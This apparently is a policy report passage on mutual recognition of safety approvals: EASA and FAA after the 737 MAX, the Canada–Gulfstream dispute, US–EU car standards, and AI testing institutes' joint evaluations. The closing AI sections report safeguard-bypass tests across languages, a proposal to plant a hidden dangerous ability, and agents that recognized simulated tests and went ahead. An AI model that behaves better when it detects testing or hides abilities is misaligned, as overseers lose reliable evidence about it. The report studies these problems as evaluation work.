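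### MCAS under today's rules

If Boeing applied for the MAX now, under Revision 7 of the procedures, the project would be Non-Basic because the new engines make it a significant change. That classification alone would not make EASA review MCAS. EASA reviewed the original MAX too, and its specialists must still justify each subject they add to their work plan. The table covers the criteria that could apply to MCAS.

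| Criterion | Would it bring MCAS into EASA's review? |
|---|---|
| Safety Emphasis Item | Only if EASA had already listed a subject that covered it |
| Special condition | Only if someone had first recognized that MCAS was novel enough to need one |
| Significant change | Possibly. MCAS was there because of how the aircraft handled with the new engines, but EASA would have to make the connection |
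| New way of showing compliance | Probably not. Boeing used an ordinary safety assessment with a bad assumption in it |
| New technology | Arguably not. Earlier 737s already had software that moved the stabilizer |
| Existing technology used in a questionable way | Yes, because one faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands, but only if EASA knew that |
| Effect on crew training | It should have, but Boeing had not included MCAS in pilots' training |
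| The FAA's own judgment | Only if the FAA had understood how powerful MCAS had become |

The criteria fit MCAS well in hindsight, but applying them in 2012 would have depended on an accurate description of the system from Boeing or the FAA. The main exception is the published list of Safety Emphasis Items, because EASA can add a whole subject to it without waiting for anyone to call a particular design new. An entry for any software that can move a main control surface without the pilots' command would have covered MCAS, if someone had thought to add it before the crashes.

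EASA would have had another chance during technical familiarization, when its specialists could ask how the engines changed the aircraft's handling and what Boeing had done about it. A good engineer might have found MCAS this way. Test flights would probably have revealed less, because MCAS stayed inactive in normal flight and behaved as intended when its sensors were working.

Even if EASA had learned about MCAS, it might still have missed the danger. The safety assessment rated an unintended movement as a "major" failure that pilots could handle, so the assessment would have looked routine, and EASA's specialists would have needed a specific reason to read it. The crashes now give them a reason to read assessments of systems like MCAS, but not one that contains a different mistake that hasn't yet caused a crash.

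EASA could reduce its dependence on the FAA by reading some assessments at random, without having to give a reason. But if an aircraft had 100 system assessments and EASA read 10, it would have a 10% chance of reading the one for MCAS. If its reviewers then had a 50% chance of spotting the bad assumption, the overall chance of finding the problem would be 5%. Random reading might make manufacturers more careful, but it would be a poor way to find a particular flaw.

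The United States has since addressed part of the problem at its source through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, and how that system could fail. Boeing would now have to disclose a function like MCAS even if its engineers thought it was a minor addition to an old system, and the FAA would then know enough to tell EASA. This is a bigger improvement than anything in the Non-Basic criteria, but it still depends on Boeing's engineers understanding how the system could fail, and it is aimed at the kind of flaw that caused the two MAX crashes.

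### EASA's closer look at American designs

In early 2021 Ky said that EASA would be more involved in American projects and would review them more independently. The agreement with the United States already let EASA examine the novel parts of a design, so this did not require a new treaty. EASA kept the agreement in force and continued to accept most of the FAA's work, but its specialists looked harder at the parts they were entitled to review.

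Some US lawmakers objected to Ky's proposal, and there is a reasonable case against it. The United States agreed to accept European findings on the understanding that Europe would accept American ones. If EASA repeated more of the FAA's work, American manufacturers would face more fees and delays, and the FAA might start repeating more of EASA's. EASA also has a limited number of specialists, and any who rechecked sound American designs would have less time for European ones.

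But the crashes had shown that the understanding was based partly on a mistaken view of how thorough the FAA's review had been. The agencies' later agreements to reduce their involvement in low-risk projects suggest a sensible compromise, in which EASA could examine a new Boeing airliner more closely without rechecking every seat modification.

The 777X, a larger airliner that Boeing developed from the 777, became the first big test of this closer scrutiny. Boeing had planned to deliver the first one in 2020. In January 2021 it moved the date to late 2023 and, after discussions with regulators, said it would change the electronics that operate the flight controls. EASA was among the regulators that had questioned the design.

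The FAA had become more demanding too. In May 2021 it refused to let Boeing begin the flight tests that count toward certification, partly because one of the aircraft had pitched without a command from the pilots during a flight the previous December. It didn't allow those tests to begin until July 2024. Because both regulators were cautious, it is impossible to say how much of the delay came from EASA, and even Boeing may not know which of them it would have satisfied sooner.

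#### From design to production

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts that should have held the panel in place. The design was sound, so a more thorough validation by EASA would not have prevented the accident.

EASA relies on the FAA to oversee Boeing's factories, as the FAA relies on EASA for Airbus plants in Europe. In March 2024 Luc Tytgat, EASA's acting head, warned that the agency would stop accepting the US approval of Boeing's production if it had to. He also said he was reassured by how Boeing was responding.

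This would have been a much harsher step than reviewing another part of a design. EASA can examine a flight control system once and then approve every aircraft that uses it, but a factory can make a new mistake on each aircraft. If EASA rejected the FAA's oversight, it would have to check every Boeing aircraft bound for Europe some other way or stop accepting them. Neither would be easy for airlines waiting for new aircraft, so the warning was probably most useful for putting pressure on Boeing and the FAA.

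#### EASA says it trusts the FAA again

By March 2026 EASA's new executive director, Florian Guillermet, was speaking very differently, telling Hepher and Plucinska of Reuters that the two agencies were "working now as trustful partners". Guillermet said that on both certification and production, EASA was trusting the FAA "to do the right things" and had no indication that the FAA was neglecting its work or that Boeing was responding badly.

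This statement from EASA's head is encouraging because the agency has spent years examining Boeing aircraft more closely and now has better evidence about the FAA than it did in 2017. But an absence of bad signs is weaker evidence than it sounds, since EASA had none about MCAS before the Lion Air crash either. It would be more informative to know how many subjects EASA now adds to its work plans for American airliners, compared with 2017 and 2021, and how often it finds something the FAA missed.

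Shepardson reports in *US, Europe near approval of Boeing 737 MAX 7, 10 airplanes* that in June 2026 the two agencies were also working on an agreement to share data for certification and risk management. The agreement could help with the problem that MCAS exposed if it lets EASA's specialists see how a design changed after Boeing first described it. If it covers only reports of incidents in service, it will instead help them act faster after something goes wrong.

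### The MAX 7, MAX 10 and 777X

The FAA certified the MAX 7, the smallest of the family, on August 3, 2026, as reported in AFP's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate*. It certified the MAX 10, the largest, on October 20, after a test program that included nearly 1,000 flights and more than 2,000 flight hours. According to Ryan, the MAX 10 is the first commercial aircraft the FAA has certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law, which also added to the rules on safety assessments and on how pilots interact with the aircraft.

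With these two approvals, the FAA has certified all four models in the MAX family (Haynes, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification*). European airlines also need EASA's approval, which matters to Ryanair, one of the customers that have together placed 1,555 orders for the MAX 10. In June, Guillermet called validating the MAX 10 a top priority. Chris Rocheleau, the FAA's deputy administrator, expected EASA to approve both models at the same time as the FAA or very soon after.

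Even if EASA decides on the MAX 10 at about the same time as the FAA, it will have done its own review instead of going back to accepting the FAA's conclusions unread. EASA had asked to check the sensor improvement, updated safety assessments and Boeing's new methods for writing them, among other things. In June its specialists were still working through what Guillermet described as a "very, very intense" final set of documents. Rocheleau said the FAA wanted "a comfort level between our two authorities" before the aircraft flew. The two agencies' MAX approvals in 2017 also came in the same month, but EASA knew far less about the aircraft it was approving then.

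The FAA held up certification of the MAX 10 at the end of September because of a software problem that affected automated navigation when pilots abandon some landings and climb away. While the agency was investigating, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy complained that certification was too difficult and slow, according to the German report *USA wollen neue Verkehrsflugzeuge schneller zertifizieren*. Duffy also said there was no sign that the software was unsafe. The FAA let certification go ahead only after it had examined the problem and reached the same conclusion. For EASA, this is more useful evidence about the FAA than a general assurance, because the FAA delayed an approval while its own government was asking for faster ones.

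The 777X still has no certificate. As of September 2026, Boeing planned to put it into service in 2027, and its engine supplier was confident that a durability problem with an engine seal would not delay that, according to KSL's *GE Aerospace confident GE9X mid-seal issue will not delay Boeing 777X entry*. But the German report *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X* explains that Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, announced further delays the same month because the engine had not yet received its own approval.

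On October 27 Ortberg said the FAA had still not authorized Boeing to complete the certification flight tests, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (2026). In November Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* described certification as "heading for yet another delay". These latest problems concern the engine and the FAA's own approval, not a dispute between the FAA and EASA.

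## Trade pressure on safety recognition

Canada took a long time to approve four American business jets without explaining the delay in detail, unlike EASA, which gave detailed reasons when it stopped relying on the FAA's judgment of the 737 MAX. On January 29, 2026, President Trump said Canada was in effect banning the jets' sale, and threatened to cancel US approval of Canadian-built aircraft until Canada approved the jets. Canada approved all four within 25 days.

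### Gulfstream's missing Canadian approvals

Gulfstream, a Georgia company whose main rival is Bombardier of Montreal, makes the four jets. By April 2025 the FAA and EASA had approved all of them, but Transport Canada had approved none.

| Model | FAA approval | EASA approval | Application to Canada | Canadian approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G500 | 2018 | Before the dispute | About 2020 | February 15, 2026 |
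| G600 | 2019 | Before the dispute | About 2020 | February 15, 2026 |
| G700 | March 29, 2024 | May 15, 2024 | 2024 | February 23, 2026 |
| G800 | April 16, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 2024 | February 23, 2026 |

*Transport Canada Certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800* (Lynch, 2026) gives the application dates. They make the G500 and G600 delay harder to explain than the G700 delay, since Canada took about six years over two aircraft that were already in service elsewhere, but about two years at most over the G700. EASA took seven years from application to approval for the G700, but the FAA hadn't finished certifying it for nearly all of that time.

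AIN's *Trump Calls for Type Certificate Revocation of All Bombardier Globals* reports that Trump announced in the January post that the United States was revoking the certificates of Bombardier's Global Express jets and "all Aircraft made in Canada". He also threatened a 50 percent tariff on Canadian aircraft if Canada didn't correct the situation immediately. A White House spokesman then said that the order would not affect aircraft already in service. Without that exception, the order could have grounded a large fleet. Fliegerfaust's *Gulfstream certification* (2026) cites a Reuters count of about 5,425 Canadian-made aircraft on the US register.

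Bombardier replied that it employed more than 3,000 people in the United States and that its aircraft met FAA standards. The complaint was about how Canada treated Gulfstream, so nobody had disputed either point.

The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, made a more careful version of that complaint on February 2. As quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FAA Backs Trump's Attacks on Canada Over Airplane Certifications* (2026), he questioned whether other countries put as many resources into certifying American products as the FAA puts into theirs, and said "we just want a level playing field". That is a reasonable thing to ask of a partner, but published figures can't show whether the effort is equal. GAO had already found the FAA's data too unreliable to compare validation times between countries. Matching resources would also be an odd standard for Canada, which has a much smaller regulator. Comparing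 how long each country takes to validate similar aircraft would be fairer.

Canada's transport department said it wanted to protect safety while "maintaining market access on both sides of the border", according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat* (2026). Transport minister Steven MacKinnon said ministers don't interfere in certification. But market access is a concern for trade officials, and an engineer reviewing a fuel system shouldn't have to consider it.

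By February 10, Bedford thought the two sides had resolved the issues, according to AIAA's *FAA Chief Says Canada Nears Certification of Long-Delayed Gulfstream Jets* (2026). The first two approvals came five days later and the others on February 23. The approvals let the White House claim a win, according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats* (2026). MacKinnon denied that they resulted from political pressure, telling reporters that "there were applications in", according to The Deep Dive's *Canada Certifies Gulfstream G700 and G800 Jets, Closing Aviation Dispute With Washington*.

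### The unfinished fuel-icing test

Jet fuel contains a little water, which can freeze on a long, cold flight. The ice can block a pipe or filter and starve an engine of fuel. In 2008 ice in the fuel system cut the thrust of both engines on a British Airways Boeing 777 as it approached Heathrow, and the aircraft landed short of the runway.

Manufacturers therefore have to show that a fuel system keeps working when ice may form in it. Gulfstream had not finished doing so for the G700 and G800. According to FlightGlobal's *FAA exempts G700 and G800 from fuel-icing certification rules*, the FAA temporarily exempted both aircraft from some of the rules while they were still in testing. Gulfstream had asked for three years in which to develop and run a full-scale test of the fuel system, according to an FAA notice quoted in Niles's *Fuel Icing Issue May Be Stalling G700/800 Canadian Certification*.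 The exemption runs until the end of 2026.

Niles suggests that Canada may have been waiting for Gulfstream to finish its work on fuel icing. That would have been a legitimate reason to wait, and US approval of the G700 and G800 was conditional on the same work. But the exemption doesn't cover the G500 and G600, so it can't explain their longer delay. Canada also approved the G700 and G800 with the issue still open. If fuel icing held them up, Transport Canada must have changed its mind by February 23, and it hasn't said why.

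Other regulators had accepted the same gap. In June 2025, EASA's data sheet listed a "deviation", or permitted departure from a rule, for water and ice in the fuel systems of both jets. The British regulator's data sheet still listed one for the G700 on March 27, 2026 (UK CAA, 2026). Canada's approval therefore appears no more lenient than Europe's.

As of early December 2026, neither Gulfstream nor the FAA appears to have announced that the test is complete. If Gulfstream misses the deadline, the FAA will have to decide whether to extend the exemption. An extension would be awkward for the US government because it would make waiting for the results look more reasonable.

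### What the public record cannot show about Canada's reasons

Some evidence suggests that Canada was already close to approving the G500 and G600. Fliegerfaust reports that on December 10, 2025, seven weeks before the threat, Transport Canada approved a special condition on how the two jets would operate without normal electrical power. Regulators usually write such conditions only for applications they intend to process.

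Other evidence suggests that the threat sped up the approvals. Canada approved four aircraft models in just over a week after years without approving any of them. An official signed the certificate for the first two on a Sunday. Transport Canada's *Type Certificate Data Sheet* (2026) also lists only three individual aircraft as eligible, two G500s and one G600. Adding any others requires a further review of their configuration and manuals. This limit may be normal practice, or Transport Canada may have approved what it could quickly and left the rest for later.

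The data sheet adds nine Canadian requirements for the G500 and eight for the G600, on subjects such as stall warnings, flap controls and operation after the aircraft has stood in extreme cold. Niles, in *Canada Certifies G500, G600 With ‘Additional Requirements’*, describes these as areas where the jets apparently fell short. This is probably a misreading, because the requirements come from Canada's published airworthiness manual and are part of the list of rules against which Canada approved the design. Niles acknowledges that outsiders don't know whether they caused the delay.

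Outsiders can't judge the delay because there is no public record of what Transport Canada asked Gulfstream, when it asked, or how long Gulfstream took to answer. Over those six years, the regulator may have held up the application, or the company may have been in no hurry. AIN notes that manufacturers sometimes don't seek a country's approval until they have a customer there.

Slow certification alone is also poor evidence of protectionism. Gulfstream's president, Mark Burns, complained in November 2026 that certifying the G500, G600 and G700 with the FAA had felt like starting over each time, although the jets have much in common, according to AIN's *Gulfstream’s Mark Burns Pushes for Evolving Aircraft Certification Process* (2026). Gulfstream is an American company, so the FAA had no reason to protect its Canadian competitor Bombardier from it.

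### Whether the United States could revoke certificates over trade

The US–Canada aviation safety agreement, signed in June 2000, commits both governments to making it easier to accept each other's approvals. Under its detailed procedures, Transport Canada can rely on FAA findings, much as EASA does. But each authority still issues its own certificate and can ask questions or add requirements before it does. Canada therefore didn't have to approve a Gulfstream just because the FAA had. If the two sides disagree about how the agreement applies, they are supposed to consult each other, and no outside tribunal can decide for them.

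US law makes it hard to revoke a certificate in retaliation. Under section 44709 of Title 49 of the US Code, the FAA can revoke one if it investigates and decides that safety and the public interest require it. The company can normally respond first and can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board and then to the courts. The government would have to show a safety reason even if it argued that winning a trade dispute was in the public interest.

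Blocking only new aircraft would raise a similar problem. Section 44704 requires the FAA to issue a certificate of airworthiness when an aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA must also act consistently with US international agreements, including the Chicago Convention. Under Article 33 of the convention, which decided the DC-10 case, a Canadian-registered Bombardier could probably still fly into the United States, but the article would not help an American owner whose Bombardier is on the US register.

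Revoking certificates purely over trade would therefore probably be illegal. No court has ruled on this, because the FAA doesn't appear to have issued an order. John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, said such a step would be unprecedented (Newsday, 2026). 620 CKRM reported that experts also doubted a president could decertify aircraft at all, since that is normally the FAA's job.

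A threat can work even if a court would eventually block the threatened action. Anyone considering buying a Bombardier would have had to weigh the risk of owning an aircraft that couldn't fly during the litigation. The tariff threat didn't depend on aviation law, although the Supreme Court was then considering whether the president's tariff orders were legal.

### China's C919 and an unfamiliar regulator

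EASA faces a different problem with the C919, an airliner that China's state-owned manufacturer COMAC built to compete with the 737 and the Airbus A320. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) certified it in September 2022, and it began carrying passengers in May 2023. COMAC has also applied to EASA for certification, and in April 2025 Guillermet said that approval would take another three to six years.

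The EU and China have had an aviation safety agreement in force since 2020, but EASA has far less experience with the CAAC than with the FAA. EASA knows some parts of the aircraft well, including its American-French engine, which it certified in 2016. It has much less basis for judging how Chinese officials assess a flight control system, or how readily they would challenge a state-owned manufacturer, and signing an agreement doesn't provide one. The FAA spent years observing how the CAAC certified COMAC's earlier and smaller ARJ21, but never approved that aircraft for the United States.

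EASA therefore has good reason to check more of a Chinese airliner than of an American one. But Europe also has a large commercial interest in the outcome, because Airbus would lose sales to a successful C919. To judge whether that interest affects the review, an outsider could compare EASA's demands with what it would ask of a European company building its first airliner, and could see whether EASA reviews less of COMAC's second application. If EASA still repeats all of the CAAC's checks after gaining experience with the agency, inexperience will no longer be a convincing explanation.

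### US and European car standards

In a joint statement on August 21, 2025, the United States and the EU said they intended to "accept and provide mutual recognition to each other's standards" for cars, as part of a wider deal on tariffs. The FAA and EASA had compared their aircraft rules and worked together for years before they accepted each other's findings, but for cars the governments announced the goal of recognition first.

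The two systems also check cars differently. In the EU, a national authority must approve a model before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that its own cars meet federal standards, and the government tests some of them afterward. If Europe recognized American cars, it would often be relying on the manufacturer's own certification, because there is no American government approval to recognize.

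Road-safety groups, including the European Transport Safety Council, objected that Europe would admit more dangerous vehicles. EU rules require new cars to protect pedestrians in a collision and to have automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping systems. The United States has no equivalent pedestrian standard, and its rule on automatic braking doesn't take effect until 2029. The groups also pointed out that road deaths have fallen by about a third in the EU since 2010 but risen by about a fifth in the United States. The trend supports their case only weakly, because Americans drive more, and speed limits and road design also affect how many people die.

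The European Commission replied that the deal left the EU free to set its own rules. Carmakers have long argued that the two sets of standards provide similar protection overall. Researchers at the University of Michigan and Chalmers University in Sweden tested this in 2015 for an earlier trade negotiation. They found that European cars protected occupants better in front and side collisions, while American cars protected them better in rollovers. Neither set of standards was clearly better for occupants, but this doesn't answer the objection about pedestrians.

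The tariff part of the deal moved much faster than the part on standards. By late September 2025 the United States had cut its tariff on European cars to 15 percent, but at the end of the year neither side had changed its law to accept cars built only to the other's standards. A president can change some tariffs by order, but recognition would require both sides to amend detailed safety legislation, and in Europe the Parliament and member states would have to agree.

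### Telling a safety objection from protectionism

Governments have already agreed on some ways to expose disguised trade barriers. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* requires regulators to tell applicants what is missing from a file and how long a decision should take. Regulators must also treat foreign products no worse than similar domestic ones and have a way to review complaints. A separate agreement on civil aircraft, which Canada and the United States both signed, applies these rules to aircraft certification.

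Published reasons let other experts check an objection. EASA's published data sheet for the G700, for example, bars the jet from flying after January 31, 2027, or beyond 1,000 flights, without updated engine software, because of a fault that could cause uncontrollably high thrust. Fliegerfaust argues that Canada should likewise have published any objections and the evidence it needed to resolve them. Some of that evidence would have been commercially secret, though Gulfstream could have agreed to release it. Published reasons can also mislead, because every aircraft raises some genuine technical questions, and a regulator that wanted to protect a local company could keep asking them.

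Without a deadline, a regulator can block a product for years and never have to defend a refusal. But deadlines can push it to approve something it hasn't finished checking, and they may achieve little if it can pause the deadline whenever it has a question. Trump's threat acted as a particularly bad deadline because it depended on how much Canada stood to lose, not on how much work Transport Canada still had to do.

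A better test of equal treatment would compare Gulfstream with imported business jets from a country that wasn't in a trade dispute with Canada. Comparing it with Bombardier wouldn't be enough, because Canada is the certificating authority for Bombardier and has to review the whole design. Equal rules can still have unequal effects. Europe's pedestrian standards are harder for large pickup trucks to meet, and those trucks are mostly American, but the standards also apply to European manufacturers and protect people who never chose to buy the truck. A regulator may also have a sound reason to treat two applicants differently, as with the C919.

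A dispute procedure gives a frustrated government something to try before it threatens tariffs. It works best when technical specialists decide whether a safety objection is sound and senior officials only make sure they reach a decision. The FAA and EASA's procedures start this way. If a dispute reaches people who also negotiate trade, they may drop a valid objection in exchange for a lower tariff, or keep a weak one to bargain with. Formal trade litigation is slow, and the WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a country that loses can block the ruling by appealing.

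## What AI testing institutes share, and what recognition would require

In the Gulfstream dispute, Canada had an American approval to accept or question. Most governments have no such approval for AI models, because developers can usually release a model without a license. Governments do have AI testing institutes, which evaluate advanced models, sometimes before release. Ten of these institutes belong to an international network and have begun testing models together.

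### A network that can't approve anything

Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is coordinating it in 2026. The network now focuses on the science of evaluation, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes, according to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*.

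The network has no power to approve, block or recall a model. The British and American institutes can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. On May 5, 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The developers may give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* explains that the broader testing program President Trump ordered in June is also voluntary.

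The EU is the main exception. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand information about a general-purpose model and evaluate it. The Commission can then order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

In the terms of medicines regulation, the network harmonizes methods and its members share some work. It has no procedure for recognizing a member's decisions, and most members make no decisions that others could recognize. The network's summary of its second joint exercise, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that any system was unsafe or fit for release.

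### Three joint exercises

The network has published three joint testing exercises, all of them meant to compare methods rather than judge models.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Four unnamed models working as agents, two on each subject |
| Subjects | Math, reading and general knowledge | Safeguards in ten languages, and hacking | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking |
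| Leaders | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Who ran models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, UK, Japan, Australia | Singapore, UK, Australia, France, South Korea, EU |

The United States took no part in the third exercise. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) coded each member's role in all three exercises for *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* and found no documented model runs by Kenya or Canada. In July 2025 Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. Adan and colleagues caution that the reports may leave out some work, and that Canada and Kenya may have chosen their roles. Still, an institute that has never run such a test will find it harder to judge whether another institute ran one well.

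#### Settings

In the first exercise, three institutes gave Llama the same benchmark of school math problems, showed it eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore measured 89.9 percent, the UK 94.8 and the US 96.4, according to the network's report, *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The institutes then shared their code and read each other's transcripts. They traced the differences to limits on answer length and to the software that extracted the final answer, and Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 percent.

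A reading test produced a larger gap, which wasn't due to a mistake. The model scored 73.3 in the UK, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the US, where the testers had let it reason step by step and had spent more time refining its instructions. The US score is the better guide to what a skilled user could get from the model, but the lower scores may be closer to what an ordinary user would see.

It is hard to predict which settings will matter. In the third exercise, one of the two models in the hacking tests did worse as testers raised the "temperature", which controls how random its output is, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the amount of text the agents could process barely increased their successes. But the agents ran into faults in the test computers on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. An institute that saw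 only the final score could not tell whether the model or the test computer caused a failure.

#### Translation

For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts that tested whether models would help with crimes, privacy violations or copyright infringement, and whether their safeguards could be bypassed. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English. In Kiswahili, the two models' rates of acceptable answers differed by up to 31 percentage points, depending on the type of harm. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

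Even a well-translated prompt can be a bad test. One prompt asked for help that would violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian reviewers, assessing answers for Cantonese speakers in Canada, pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016, so an answer that was unacceptable in one country could be lawful in another.

Agents were harder still to test across languages, because the institutes also had to translate parts of the software tools the agents used. Sometimes a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, and the tool failed.

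#### The judge

The institutes used language models to score most answers and had people check the scores. In the second exercise, the automated scores differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9 percent of Japanese answers and 15 percent of Telugu answers, and the rate was above 5 percent in six of the ten languages. Most often, these differences arose when the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful help, and the scoring model passed the answer because of the warning.

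The two judges used in the third exercise did worse. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one disagreed with people on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Both were usually too lenient, although in Mandarin they were stricter than people. Disagreement tended to be highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

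Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. Reviewers in the second exercise sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. In the third, institutes disagreed about whether some tasks, such as a request to unblock a website, were malicious.

The definition of a pass also affects what a score means. In the third exercise, the better agent passed 33 to 57 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed 14 to 35 percent. An agent could fail by acting unsafely, but also by refusing a harmless request or being unable to use its tools. The pass rates therefore reflect competence as well as safety, and a government would misread them by treating them as a measure of danger.

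### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the network published eight points of consensus. Evaluators should:

- decide what they want to learn before they start
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test
- match the settings to the purpose, whether that is a model's best performance or its ordinary use
- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts
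- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- state how uncertain the results are, and make the tests realistic
- consider different languages and cultures

The members also listed five open questions: whether every test should rest on a theory of how a model could cause harm, what to test first when money is short, which details to keep secret, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a complete AI system instead of the model alone.

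UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's July meeting in Seoul. Three institutes published answers in time for it. Singapore's institute discussed how to test complete systems. Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or bypass a model's safeguards. France's institute advised evaluators to work out which decision a test will inform, then start with a cheap version of the test.

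At the same time, the network completed its first detailed guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which addresses several problems from the joint exercises. Evaluators should keep full logs, record the exact model version and settings, and compare automated judges with human judges on a sample of answers. They should also refine their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another. Otherwise they may tune the test until the model does well on those questions.

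This guidance is useful but covers only the simplest tests. It leaves out agents, attempts to bypass safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, and the interpretation of results. A government deciding whether to let a model be sold would probably care most about those subjects.

### One model release, six requirements

The arrangements for aircraft and medicines suggest six things that recognition of AI tests would need.

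| Requirement | Example from aircraft or medicines | AI testing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A common test report | The Common Technical Document | Agreed principles, but no agreed template |
| A lead institute with full access | The certificating authority | Some early access, usually by agreement with the developer |
| A rule for what others recheck | The Basic and Non-Basic criteria | None |
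| Proof of competence | WHO's list of regulators | None |
| Notice of changes | FAA and EASA procedures for design changes | No shared rule |
| A right to act alone | The safety reservation in the US–EU aviation agreement | Governments keep it, but many institutes have no power to use it |

Suppose an American company is about to release a model. CAISI tests it first, and the UK, the EU, Singapore and Kenya want to use the results. Suppose also that all five jurisdictions have agreed that a model needs extra safeguards if it can solve half of a certain kind of hacking task. Assuming even this much agreement is optimistic. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that governments name types of tests much more readily than they set thresholds.

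The model solves 46 percent of the 200 tasks CAISI gives it. If those tasks are a random sample of all such tasks, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the true figure could be above the threshold. Different instructions could also change the score, as they did by 9 points in the reading test. The other governments therefore need the report to include the prompts, settings and transcripts as well as the score. Without common methods, such evidence is hard to check or reproduce, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues.

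**Access.** CAISI has tested a version without safeguards under its agreement with the company. To help the others before release, it would have to pass on results that the company considers secret. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) advises the two institutes against sharing such results with the whole network by default, because leaks could help rivals and make companies less cooperative. In this example, the company agrees in writing to let CAISI share the results with each country, as drug companies do under Project Orbis.

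**Rechecking.** The UK could repeat only part of the testing, concentrating on results near a threshold, new kinds of tools, and subjects where automated judges are unreliable, much as EASA uses its Non-Basic criteria. Kenya could test the safeguards in Kiswahili, which CAISI may not have done. The EU could read transcripts at random. If the scoring software had marked 6 percent of the answers wrongly, a reader who recognized every error would have about a 71 percent chance of finding at least one by reading 20 transcripts, and about a 95 percent chance by reading 50. Random reading works well for a scoring error that affects many answers, but it would have been a poor way to find MCAS, which was one flaw in one document.

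**Competence.** Singapore also has to decide whether CAISI is good at this work. Institutes differ greatly in size. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), UK AISI reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while CAISI has far less. Some institutes also depend on outsiders. For the third exercise, Australia drew on a national research agency, a university and private security firms (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). A government relying on Australia would need to know how Australia supervised these groups.

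Membership in a group is weak proof of competence, as WHO found with ICH. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national policies, gives credit to countries whose accreditation bodies have signed international recognition arrangements. Those arrangements may help one day, but a signature does little to show whether a country can test an advanced model. A direct test would be more convincing. Researchers could train a model to hide a dangerous ability, give it to every institute and see which ones find it. This would be easier than planting a realistic defect in a drug application.

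Two weeks after release, the company lets the model run for longer and connects it to new tools. The weights, the numbers the model learned in training, are the same, but it might now solve more than half of the hacking tasks. No network rule requires the company to tell CAISI, or CAISI to tell anyone else. The institutes could follow aviation in defining which changes need a new test. They could also regularly test the public version on a fixed set of questions, as a rough equivalent of WHO's "sameness" check.

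**Acting alone.** Three months later, Singapore discovers that the model helps with a new kind of fraud. It can warn the others and ask the company for a fix, but its institute can't order one. The EU can order fixes to models on its own market. If the company had published the weights, nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

By the end of this example, four governments have relied on American test results, but CAISI has made no decision for them to recognize.

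### How far the comparison holds

Frequent changes may be the easiest difference to deal with. Aircraft also change after approval, and regulators manage this by sorting the changes. Sorting is harder for AI because a small change can have a large effect, but an institute can rerun an automated test overnight, which is impossible with a flight test program.

A more serious problem is that some models recognize when someone is testing them. In the third exercise, an agent asked to create a fake identity treated the task as a simulation and went ahead. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed aware that its environment was simulated. The count doesn't show whether this awareness changed what the agents did. But if a model behaves better during a test than it does in use, every institute that uses that test will get the same reassuring result.

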